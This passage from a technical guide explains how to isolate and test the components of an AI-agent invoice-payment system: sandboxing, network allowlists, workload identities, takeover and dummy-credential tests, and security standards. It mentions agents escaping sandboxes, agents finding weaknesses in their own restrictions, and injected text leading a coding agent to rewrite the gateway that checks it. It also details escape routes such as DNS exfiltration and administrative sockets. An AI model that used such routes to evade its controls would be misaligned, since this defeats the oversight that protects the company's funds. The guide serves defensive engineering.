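The start-up times for containers and gVisor come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which also gives about 100 ms for Firecracker, 30 ms for the sandboxing tool bubblewrap and 6 ms for Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's own process sandbox. They compared Sandlock with Docker on their own workstation, but the other figures are better read as orders of magnitude. For Firecracker, AWS gives less than 125 ms on one type of server, while LWN reports 12 ms for the monitoring program and a further 125 ms until the guest's first process starts. The AWS and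 LWN figures date from Firecracker's early days.

gVisor's developers claim in *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* that its containers start "in milliseconds", which sounds much faster than 200. Part of the difference may be Docker, because gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own test to Docker. None of these figures covers fetching what the sandbox needs. *Readie* (2026) points out that software packages, datasets and images often have to come from remote storage first, which can take far longer than the boot.

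The invoice worker spends a minute on each invoice, so any of these delays is small in comparison. A coding agent that starts a new environment for each of 200 short commands would spend a total of 60 seconds on start-up with rootless Docker and about one second with Sandlock. The agent could also start one virtual machine for the whole job and run each command in its own process sandbox inside that machine.

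gVisor also adds costs while a program runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, puts them at 2 to 5 ms for each new TCP connection and 20 to 40 percent on sequential file reads. A model call in the same system takes 500 to 3,000 ms. Calculations run at full speed, so the programs that suffer are those that make many small system calls, such as a busy database.

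### gVisor or a virtual machine

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtualization over gVisor, and gVisor over a shared kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine is not automatically safer, since code that imitates hardware devices can be more complex than a system call, and some of it runs inside the host kernel.

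gVisor's developers have an interest in the answer, but their argument is a good one against a general-purpose virtual machine with dozens of virtual devices. It has less force against Firecracker, which has removed most of them. A company that can run Firecracker should use it for code from strangers. gVisor is a reasonable second choice on rented machines that do not support virtual machines of their own. Neither gives much protection against hardware side channels, through which a program learns secrets from effects such as timing.

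In all of these designs, whoever controls the host can read the memory of everything on it. Confidential virtual machines use the processor to keep even the host from reading their memory. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put an agent in one such machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor keeps the credentials, checks every file and network request, and writes the log. They separate the two because agents have escaped ordinary sandboxes, and an agent that takes over its machine also takes over any supervisor inside it.

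In the baseline test, the agent and supervisor ran together in one confidential machine. Across 12 tasks, with six runs each, splitting them raised the mean time per task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7 percent. Time on local work alone rose 33 percent, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but model calls took most of the total. The 7 percent figure is noisy because the agent took a different number of steps each time, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4 percent sooner after the split. Local time per step, which rose 28 percent, is a better measure of the slowdown. A log that an outside service protects from tampering added another 4 percent.

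The tests ran on a development board that approximates the intended hardware, so production figures will differ. Few companies need this for invoices, but it is worth considering for a firm that holds other firms' bank keys on rented machines.

### Which isolation for which component

| Component | Isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model worker | A new Firecracker machine for each invoice | Its PDF reader parses strangers' files, and a bug there could let an attacker run code |
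| Sandbox for model-written code, if there is one | A virtual machine of its own | It runs arbitrary code by design |
| Intake process | A container with gVisor | It parses strangers' mail, but its two credentials cannot move money |
| Control plane | A container, on a different host from the payment process | It reads the worker's output and connects to almost everything |
| Policy store | Its own account on the payment host, or a host of its own | Whoever can rewrite it can permit any payment |
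| Payment process | An ordinary account on a separate host, ideally in a separate cloud account | It runs only code the company chose, so the main danger comes from its neighbours |

The strongest sandbox goes around the worker, the component most likely to run an attacker's code, and the bank key is kept on a different machine. If the worker and the key shared a host, an escape from the worker's virtual machine could expose the key. A sandbox around the payment process would give less protection, because an intruder inside it would already have the key. The *Performance Guide* makes the same point about a trusted database, whose data is already inside the sandbox.

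Two machines are enough for a small company, with the payment process and policy store on one and everything else on the other. GitHub's agent and gateway containers share one virtual machine, so a kernel bug could expose the keys the agent is not supposed to reach.

For agents that run code, NVIDIA's testers explain why the operating system should enforce the limits. An agent program can inspect a command before it starts, but it has no control over the programs that the command starts in turn. A rule in the operating system covers them all. NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory:

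- Block network access except to known destinations.
- Block writing outside the working folder.
- Block writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the working folder, because other software may run commands it finds there.

The writable folders should match those the policy allows, since Jing's sandbox blocked some tasks that the policy had approved. NVIDIA recommends running the agent and everything it starts under a separate user. It also advises destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, for example weekly, so that old files and credentials do not accumulate. Starting a new worker for each invoice already meets the first option.

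### The permitted connections

Isolation is of little use if the components can then send each other anything. The invoice system needs these connections:

| Source | Destination | Protocol | Allowed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model worker | Control plane | Mutual TLS | Fetch one invoice and its orders; return one proposal |
| Model worker | Intake process | Mutual TLS | A model request without a key |
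| Control plane | Intake process | Mutual TLS | Fetch the next email |
| Control plane | Payment process | Mutual TLS | List a supplier's open orders; check a proposal; pay, with a request number and an approval number; report a payment's state; mark an invoice as paid |
| Control plane | Policy store | Mutual TLS | Request, read or revoke an approval |
| Control plane | Job database | Database protocol over TLS | Read and write job state |
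| Payment process | Policy store | Mutual TLS | Fetch signed rules; submit a stored request for approval; fetch the approval record |
| Payment process | Ledger | Database protocol over TLS | Read suppliers, orders and invoices; set the paid mark |
| Payment process | Secrets vault | Mutual TLS | Fetch "bank-payments" |
| Payment process | Bank | HTTPS | The fixed payment request; a search for past payments |
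| Intake process | Mail server | Mail protocol over TLS | Read messages |
| Intake process | Model provider | HTTPS | A model request with the key |
| Intake and payment processes | Name resolver | DNS | Look up the names on a fixed list |
| Approver's browser | Policy store | HTTPS with a personal login | Approve or refuse one request |
| Every component | Log collector | Mutual TLS | Add one record |

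The firewall should refuse any connection not listed in the table, including one from the model worker to the payment process. It should also enforce direction, since the control plane may call the payment process but the payment process never needs to call the control plane. A firewall can enforce the first three columns, but the receiving component has to enforce the fourth because a firewall cannot distinguish a request to check a proposal from a request to pay.

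The model worker is safest with no network connection. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that runs each job in a Firecracker virtual machine without a network card. Three numbered channels connect the machine to the host. One carries commands in, another carries web requests out to a proxy, and the third delivers the start-up configuration once and then closes.

The invoice worker could use a similar layout, with one channel to the control plane, another to the intake process, and a third that supplies an identity valid for one invoice. Tracekit Box is a first version, and so far only its author's tests support it, including 13 end-to-end checks that all passed. It leaves out Firecracker's "jailer", which adds a layer of confinement around the program that runs the virtual machine.

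### Name resolution and other hidden connections

A diagram of the system would probably show most of the table's rows, but would be less likely to show the services that every machine uses by default. Any of these services can connect two components that look separate.

**Name resolution.** Before a program connects to a host by name, it queries a DNS server for the address. That server may forward the query to other servers, so the query can carry data out of the sandbox even if no connection follows. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker Sandboxes applied its egress allowlist to web traffic but not to name resolution, and its built-in DNS server forwarded queries for any name. The flaw had a severity of 5.7 out of 10 and affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0.

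NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but that would not have been enough here because the queries already went through Docker's own server. The resolver also has to refuse names that are not on the list. Tracekit Box removes the problem for its sandbox by resolving names on the host, which checks the address and then connects to that same address, so nobody can change the answer between the check and the connection.

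Docker disclosed a second flaw on the same day, 18 June 2026. The product blocks ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, so that a sandbox cannot use it to reach other machines. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) explains that the software applied this block when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. The flaw began in version 0.14.0 and, like the first, ended with 0.33.0. As with CVE-2026-136998, the software had the right rule but did not always apply it.

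The invoice company could make the same mistake with a firewall script that someone ran by hand during installation. The machine should load its firewall rules at every start, before any component runs, and should leave the components off if the rules fail to load.

A firewall rule can block the usual route to a cloud metadata service, but a proxy that checks only host names would let a request through if a permitted name resolved to the service's address. Tracekit Box refuses requests to the metadata addresses of several cloud providers, whatever the allowlist contains.

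**Administrative sockets.** A socket is an endpoint that programs use to exchange messages, and some sockets accept administrators' commands. Anyone who can use Docker's socket can normally start a container with access to the host's entire disk, which gives them full control of the machine. Developers sometimes share this socket with a container so that it can start other containers, but no component of the invoice system needs it. A login for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, can be just as powerful if it allows the user to create new jobs.

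**Shared volumes.** The worker and the payment process should share no folders, because the payment process must not load anything the worker can write. If another component needs a file, the system can copy it in one direction and mount the copy read-only.

**Logging.** Every component sends records to the same collector, so an attacker who controls the collector can read whatever the components have logged. Components should be able to add records but not read or change them. The collector should also limit how much each component can send, so that a hijacked worker can't fill the disk. Text from the worker remains untrusted in the log, which matters if a second model later reads the log to look for problems.

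A backup program often runs with administrator rights on every machine and uses one login for all of them. Anyone who steals that login may get the ledger, the job history and any key stored on disk. The payment host should have its own backup account and encryption key, and the bank key should stay in the vault.

Restoring a backup can also cause duplicate payments. If the company restores last night's copy of the payment database, the payment process loses its record of today's used approvals and idempotency keys. It must reconcile its records with the bank's before it pays anything else.

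### How a component proves who it is

To enforce the permitted connections, each component must be able to identify its callers. When a program connects through a Unix socket, which works only within one machine, the receiver can get the caller's user account from the kernel. The caller cannot falsify this information, and there is no password to steal. But this check cannot distinguish between components that run under the same account.

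Between machines, the components can use mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, which protects most websites, the server presents a certificate and the visitor does not. In mutual TLS both sides do:

1. The payment process sends its certificate, a signed statement of its name and public key.
2. The control plane checks that the company's own certificate authority signed it, and that the name belongs to the payment process.
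3. The control plane sends its own certificate, and the payment process checks it in the same way.
4. Each side signs data from this connection with its private key. This proves that it has the key without revealing it.
5. The payment process looks up the caller's name in its list of permitted callers, which contains only the control plane.

Developers easily forget the last step because many libraries accept any certificate from the right authority by default. The model worker also has such a certificate, so without the list it could call the payment process.

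A shared internal password is weaker because every component that knows it can pose as any other. Callers also have to send it to each component they contact, so a hijacked log collector would learn the password that gives access to the payment process. Changing it requires updating every component at once, so people put it off.

A network address is even weaker proof of identity. At best it identifies a machine, and every program on that machine shares it. On platforms that frequently start and stop containers, an address that belonged to the control plane may belong to something else within hours. Firewall rules based on addresses are still useful as a second barrier.

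Certificates need someone to issue and renew them. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is the usual software for it. A payment process would get its identity like this:

1. A SPIRE agent on the machine proves to a central server which machine it is on.
2. The payment process connects to the agent through a local socket.
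3. The agent finds out from the kernel which account the caller uses, and compares it with a list of registered components.
4. The payment process receives a certificate for a name such as `spiffe://company.example/payment-process`, valid perhaps for an hour, and gets a new one before it expires.

The payment process needs no stored password to start this exchange, but only its user account distinguishes it from other programs. An attacker who can edit the registration list can give any program the control plane's name, so the list needs the same protection as the payment rules.

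### Red Hat's blueprint

Red Hat (2026), which sells the OpenShift platform for running containers, published a design in July for agents with such identities. Each agent gets one pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, consisting of one or more containers. A job proceeds as follows:

1. The control plane writes a description of the agent's sandbox, and a controller turns it into exactly one pod.
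2. SPIRE gives the pod an identity tied to its namespace and service account, which is Kubernetes' kind of user account for programs. The gateways get identities too.
3. A supervisor starts first inside the pod. It fetches the policy, sets up the kernel's restrictions and injects credentials, then launches the agent.
4. A helper container exchanges the pod's identity for short-lived access tokens.
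5. The agent sends each tool call to an MCP gateway. The gateway reads the claims in the token, which are signed statements about its holder, and decides whether this agent may use that tool. It never reads the prompt.
6. The gateway forwards a permitted call to the service behind it, and a central log records the decision.

In Red Hat's example, an agent that plans technicians' visits calls a route-optimisation service this way. If the agent misbehaves, an operator can stop it or revoke its access in one operation, because the pod and the identity belong to that agent alone.

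The agent has three layers of isolation, and each is designed on the assumption that the one inside it has failed. The innermost layer is the supervisor's limits on the process, the middle layer is the restrictions on the pod, with an optional small virtual machine, and the outermost is confidential computing. Red Hat maintains that even a compromised agent cannot override the supervisor's policy, because the policy is outside the agent's process. That is true for injected text and most bugs, but not for an attacker who takes over the kernel that the agent and supervisor share, which is the case Airlock was designed for.

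In the blueprint, access tokens for outside services reach the agent's pod, where an attacker could use them until they expire. The invoice company should instead give the worker's pod an identity that only the control plane and the intake process accept. The payment process would run in its own pod on a separate machine and, if the bank supports this, exchange its identity for tokens there.

The gateway checks less than the company's policy requires. A claim can show that an agent may call `pay_invoice`, but not that the company owes this supplier 1,840 euros. Red Hat acknowledges that the gateway cannot stop misuse of a permitted tool and lists human approval for high-risk actions as an open item, so the company would still have to build its own approval records.

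The article presents a design without measurements. Red Hat considers SPIFFE and SPIRE mature, but it lists the MCP gateway and the automatic setup of agents' identities as previews, and OpenShell, the planned supervisor, as alpha software. A team starting now could adopt SPIFFE identities first and use them for mutual TLS between its existing components.

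## Testing whether the separation holds

The design procedure ended by listing, for each component, what an attacker who controlled it could do. That list describes the system the team meant to build. The running system may differ, for example because a firewall rule disappeared after a restart or an old key stayed in a backup.

### Taking over one component at a time

The company gives the tester a shell under the component's own user account, in its container or virtual machine, with its workload identity and network connections. This is roughly the access an attacker would have after breaking in, so the tester does not have to find a bug or trick the model first.

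Running the test from a script in the worker's account also takes the model out of the test. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that methods for evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes of wording, and that gaps in these methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The warning applies less here because the script tries the same connections every time.

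The tests should run on a copy of the whole system, built from the same deployment files as the real one, using invented suppliers and the bank's test system. For each component, the tester finds out what it can read, contact, change and make other components do.

| Component and setup | What the tester tries | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model worker:** a shell in its virtual machine during a test invoice | Read all files and variables; connect to every other component and to an outside address; propose a different supplier, a higher amount and another credential reference | It finds only its own identity, one invoice and that supplier's orders. It reaches only the control plane and the intake process. The payment process refuses all three proposals | List of files and variables; firewall log; refusal receipts |
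| **Intake process:** a shell under its account, with test mail waiting | Send an email; call the payment process; read other accounts' files | It can read the mailbox and the model key. All three attempts fail | Mail server's log; firewall log |
| **Control plane:** a shell with its identity, and one payment waiting for approval | Pay without the approval; reuse an old approval; connect to the bank; mark an unpaid invoice as paid | The firewall blocks the bank, and the payment process refuses the rest | Refusal receipts; firewall log; bank's log |
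| **Policy store:** an administrator's shell, without the key that signs the rules | Publish altered rules; publish an old signed version; forge an approval for a supplier outside the ledger, then one for a real order | The payment process refuses the first three. The last succeeds, unless approvers sign on their own devices | Payment process's log, with the version of the rules |
| **Payment process:** a shell under its account | Pay an unknown account; exceed the bank's daily limit; add a user at the bank; delete its records from the log collector | The first succeeds, and the rest fail | Bank's log; collector's records |

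The evidence should come from a component the tester did not take over, because an intruder who controls the worker could falsify its log. The tester should also record the software and configuration versions so that later readers know which system the result applies to.

Some of these attacks succeed as expected, and the owner has to explicitly accept those exposures or change the design. One attack that is easy to overlook is marking an unpaid invoice as paid. The control plane legitimately requests this change, so if the payment process makes it without checking, an attacker can hide a debt until the supplier complains. The payment process should mark an invoice as paid only when its own records show a confirmed payment.

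The hardest thing to test is what a component can cause other components to do, because the effect may appear several steps away. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent. The attacker inherits the agent's broad access, changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the agent's identity is trusted. A test should therefore also start from components that seem unrelated to payments, such as the log collector and the backup program, and check whether anything they do leads to a request at the bank.

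### Marked dummy credentials

A marked dummy credential is an invented value that appears nowhere else, so finding it in the wrong place proves a leak. For this test, the company replaces every secret in the copied system with a different dummy in the same format. If a secret is stored in two places, each copy gets its own dummy, so the company can tell which copy leaked. A stand-in for the bank accepts the dummy payment key.

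The tester then runs ordinary invoices and some that fail, because failed runs often print more than successful ones. Afterwards, a script searches the model's input, job history, logs, crash reports, backups and approval screens. It looks for each dummy value as plain text, in base64 and in the escaped forms used in web addresses and JSON, and for each half of the value separately.

The bank's dummy credential should appear only in the vault, in the payment process's memory and in requests at the stand-in bank. The evidence is the search script, the list of places searched and every match with its time. Before trusting a clean result, the tester should plant a dummy credential in one of the searched logs and confirm that the script finds it.

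Gateways that use placeholders need a further test. In Tracekit Box, the proxy inserts the real value in one header of requests to exactly matching hosts. Ghosh says it blocks the placeholder and the real value anywhere else, but only in traffic it reads. A tester should send the placeholder to a wrong host, in a wrong header and in a request body, then repeat these requests over a connection the proxy does not decrypt. The placeholder may get out over that connection, but the real value must not.

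### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is an attempt that must succeed, and a negative control is one that must fail or receive nothing. A gateway that is switched off passes every negative control because it never gives out a credential. One of Jing's early bugs looked like strict security for the same reason. A gateway that adds the bank key to every request passes the positive control. Only a gateway that distinguishes between the two kinds of request passes both.

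The same applies to network tests. If the model worker cannot connect to the payment process, the payment process may simply be down. The control plane should therefore connect to it successfully just before and just after the worker's attempt.

Each test of a refusal should also change only one thing. If a request has both an expired approval and an altered amount, a refusal shows that at least one check works, but not which one.

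### The Corvic vault study

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Corvic Security Vault that used both kinds of control. The authors work for Corvic, which makes the vault, and ran the test in their own account. An agent's code names a connector, which is a record for one outside service, and the vault then adds that service's credential to requests for the connector's host.

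Two experiments ran on 27 September 2026, both as Python code in Corvic's sandbox. Each had one connector and a fixed list of probes, with the expected result of each probe set in advance.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code searched its environment variables, 12 common locations for credential files and the folders where systems usually mount secrets. It also tried the metadata services of Amazon's and Google's clouds. Then it called FRED, two unrelated services and three echo services, which send back the requests they receive.

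The second experiment used a GitHub connector. As a positive control, the code looked up which GitHub user it was logged in as. It also inspected the headers of its own request before sending it, searched its environment for credentials, and called two echo services and one unrelated service that requires a login.

All 16 probes met their expected security outcome:

| Control domain | Probes passed |
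|---|---|
| Credential goes only to the connector's host | 5 of 5 |
| Process environment | 2 of 2 |
| Mounted files | 2 of 2 |
| No disclosure to other services | 2 of 2 |
| Credential invisible to the calling code | 2 of 2 |
| Cloud metadata out of reach | 2 of 2 |
| Authorised connector works | 1 of 1 |

GitHub recognised the user although the code had supplied no credential. The echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's service reported that authentication was missing, even with the GitHub connector attached. Both metadata requests timed out after six seconds. Kenney and colleagues point out that a timeout shows the service was unreachable during that run but does not prove network isolation.

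The FRED connector failed because the vault had stored the key for the authorization header, while FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error, and no credential leaked. The study scored whether a connector works separately from whether it is secure, so this failure does not count against the 16, although the working GitHub call seems to be one of them.

The failure also weakens the first experiment's other results, a problem the paper does not discuss. FRED would have given the same reply if the vault had sent no key at all. The clean replies from the three echo services therefore can't show that the vault sends a credential to the right host and withholds it from the wrong ones. Most of the evidence for that comes from the second experiment, where the positive control worked.

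Kenney and colleagues list a good deal that they did not test:

- redirects, and names whose address changes between a check and the connection
- capture of refreshed OAuth tokens
- state kept in MCP sessions, and tools that use a browser
- a configured destination that an attacker has taken over
- repeated trials, or many requests at once

They also did not verify how the vault encrypts and stores credentials, how it separates customers, whether its audit log is complete, or who has administrative access. They did not verify deletion, rotation speed, compliance certificates, or the rules for requests to hosts they did not try. They recommend independent penetration testing as a next step.

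Neither experiment included an attacker trying to steer a model. Kenney and colleagues instead used their judgement to rate eight threats on a scale up to 25. Adding the vault lowered their rating for prompt injection from 25 to 12, and for an over-privileged connector from 20 to 15. The connector's rating falls less because a vault doesn't limit what a valid credential can do.

### How much 16 passes can show

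Suppose the 16 probes were independent random trials, each with the same probability *p* of failing. The chance that all 16 pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

A system that failed 17 percent of the time would still pass all 16 trials about one time in 20. The tester would need 59 consecutive passes to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 5 percent, and 299 to lower it to 1 percent.

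Even the 17 percent does not strictly apply to the Corvic study, because its probes were chosen deliberately and several of them, such as the echo services, test the same mechanism. The study itself states that no confidence interval is meaningful for this design. An attacker also chooses requests deliberately, looking for the one kind for which the separation fails.

Repeating the same request would therefore add little. Docker's proxy could have passed 299 tests with lower-case host names and still have exposed tokens when a request used capitals. Repetition does help find faults that depend on timing, such as mishandling two payments that arrive at once, but new kinds of test cases are better for finding other faults.

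### Faults in the middle of a job

The takeover tests measure what each component can do while the others are working normally. Another set checks what happens when something changes or breaks during a job.

| Test and setup | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered approval:** after the director approves 1,840 euros, change the amount in the stored request; in a second run, change the supplier's bank account in the ledger | The hashes differ, and the payment process refuses both | Refusal receipts with both hashes; no request in the bank's log |
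| **Reused approval:** after a payment, send its approval with a second request; repeat after restarting the payment process, and with two requests at the same moment | The bank receives one payment per approval | Record of used approvals; bank's log |
| **Unavailable policy store:** block the connection, then request payments of 800 euros after 5 and 20 minutes | The first goes through. The second fails, because the copy of the rules has gone more than 15 minutes without confirmation. Mail continues | Receipts with the version of the rules; the alarm |
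| **Crash at each step:** stop the control plane just before and just after each of the job's five steps; also stop the payment process before it sends a request and before it stores the reply | The bank books each invoice at most once, and a doubtful payment becomes "unknown" | Event history next to the bank's list of payments |
| **Changed destination:** have the stand-in bank redirect to another server; change the bank's address in a software update; write its name in capitals | The dummy key never reaches the other server, and the update needs new approval | All headers that the other server received |
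| **Lost audit records:** have eight programs each write 1,000 numbered records at once, then stop the collector for a minute | The collector ends up with all 8,000, and records from the outage arrive late | Count of records and list of missing numbers |
| **Revocation during a job:** withdraw an approval just before payment; in other runs, revoke the bank key and the control plane's identity | No new request succeeds after a delay that the company has set in advance | Time of revocation and time of the last accepted request |

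The 800-euro payments need no human approver. A larger payment would fail at once without the policy store because the payment process could not fetch its approval record, and the test would not show how old the rules were.

One of the crash tests should keep the control plane off for longer than the bank stores idempotency keys. A restart after two minutes tests the retry but not the rule that stops retries when a key is too old.

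Revoking an identity may take effect later than the team expects. The components check certificates when they connect, so a component whose certificate has been revoked may be able to keep sending requests over a connection that was already open. The tester should open the connection first, revoke the identity and then send a request over that connection. If the request succeeds, the payment process needs to close old connections regularly or recheck the caller on each request.

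The audit test has to have several programs write to the log at once, because Jing's log lost records under simultaneous writes. It should also include an outage long enough to fill the senders' local storage. Once that storage is full, the payment process should stop making payments, because it can no longer record them.

### An assessor's checklist

The components are separate in name only if one person, secret or program controls them all, even when they run separately. An assessor who looks only at the running processes will miss this shared control.

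| What to examine | Pass condition | Sign of nominal separation |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | No single account can change the rules, the payment process and the logs | One administrator account for every machine |
| Identities | The model worker's identity works only for its two permitted connections | One shared secret or certificate for all components |
| Deployment | A change to the payment process or the rules needs a second person's review | One deployment pipeline can replace every component on one person's word |
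| Credentials | The bank's dummy turns up only where expected | A spare key in the worker's settings, the deployment system or a backup |
| Connections | Every connection missing from the permitted list fails, while the listed ones work | Shared folders, an administrative socket, or a firewall that allows all internal traffic |
| Approvals | The payment process checks the approval record itself | It accepts a field that reads "approved" from the control plane |
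| Faults | The company can show results for every test in the previous table | A setting skips the policy check when the store is down |
| Revocation | The staff on duty have carried out a timed drill in the past six months | Only one person knows how to do it |

If the deployment pipeline, which builds and installs software, can install code on the payment host, whoever controls the pipeline can get the bank key, however well the running components are separated. The risk is greatest when a coding agent can edit the pipeline's own scripts, because injected text could then cause the agent to rewrite the gateway that checks its requests. The payment host should accept only software signed with a key that the ordinary pipeline does not hold, and a person should review the change before signing.

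A company with a single administrator cannot pass the test in the first row. Its separation still protects the bank key from a malicious invoice, but not from someone who steals the administrator's login. The company can ask the bank to notify a director directly about each payment and to enforce a daily limit that the administrator cannot raise.

### Official standards and guidance

The administrator row corresponds to AC-5, separation of duties, in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to separate, and to define access rights that support this. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it for moderate- and high-impact systems. The discussion attached to the control includes the rule that people who administer access should not also administer the audit records. At the invoice company,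 whoever assigns permissions in the policy store should therefore have no rights over the log collector.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* explains that breaches of this separation can span systems, so organisations should consider all their systems together. An employee's rights in the ledger and at the bank might each be modest but together let them invent a supplier and pay it. But AC-5 concerns people's duties and access rights, so a company could meet it and still run the PDF reader in the same process as the bank key. An assessor therefore needs the takeover tests as well.

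The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, an organisation known for web security standards, is closer to a test plan. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including ones on access control and identity, agents, MCP, and logging. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels and advises most production systems to aim for at least the second. A companion wiki suggests audit steps and evidence for every requirement.

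An assessor should cite a requirement's version along with its number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbers may change. That example requires verifying that agents' identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule. A system in which every component shares one identity would meet this requirement if the shared credentials rotated each month, but it would still fail the checklist above because the identity is shared.

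The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners supports many of the tests here. It recommends separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", a cryptographic identity for each agent, no write access to logs, and regular third-party reviews. It also calls for a central policy decision on every request, whereas the payment process in the invoice design decides each request from a signed copy of the rules. The company should therefore keep the outage test as evidence that an old copy stops working.

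The guidance also recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny a message. But signed approvals and receipts provide proof of an individual message that an outsider can verify, which mutual TLS does not.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Paying invoices is hard to describe that way. But the same document provides for human approval of high-stakes actions, so it does not seem to rule them out. A cautious company could let the agent read and match invoices but require a person to approve every payment, which means lowering the 1,000-euro approval threshold in its policy to zero.

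The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued further advice on 20 August, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends separating the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model. The NCSC also advises giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in their own restrictions, and DIGIT reports that the agency encourages organisations to validate their configurations regularly. The invoice company can do this by running the connection and dummy-credential tests after every deployment and the full set of tests a few times a year.

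NIST has not yet settled how agents should prove their identity. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft raises questions about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Because the draft consists mainly of questions, an assessor has nothing to certify against, and a supplier who claims that its agents comply with it should have to explain what that means.
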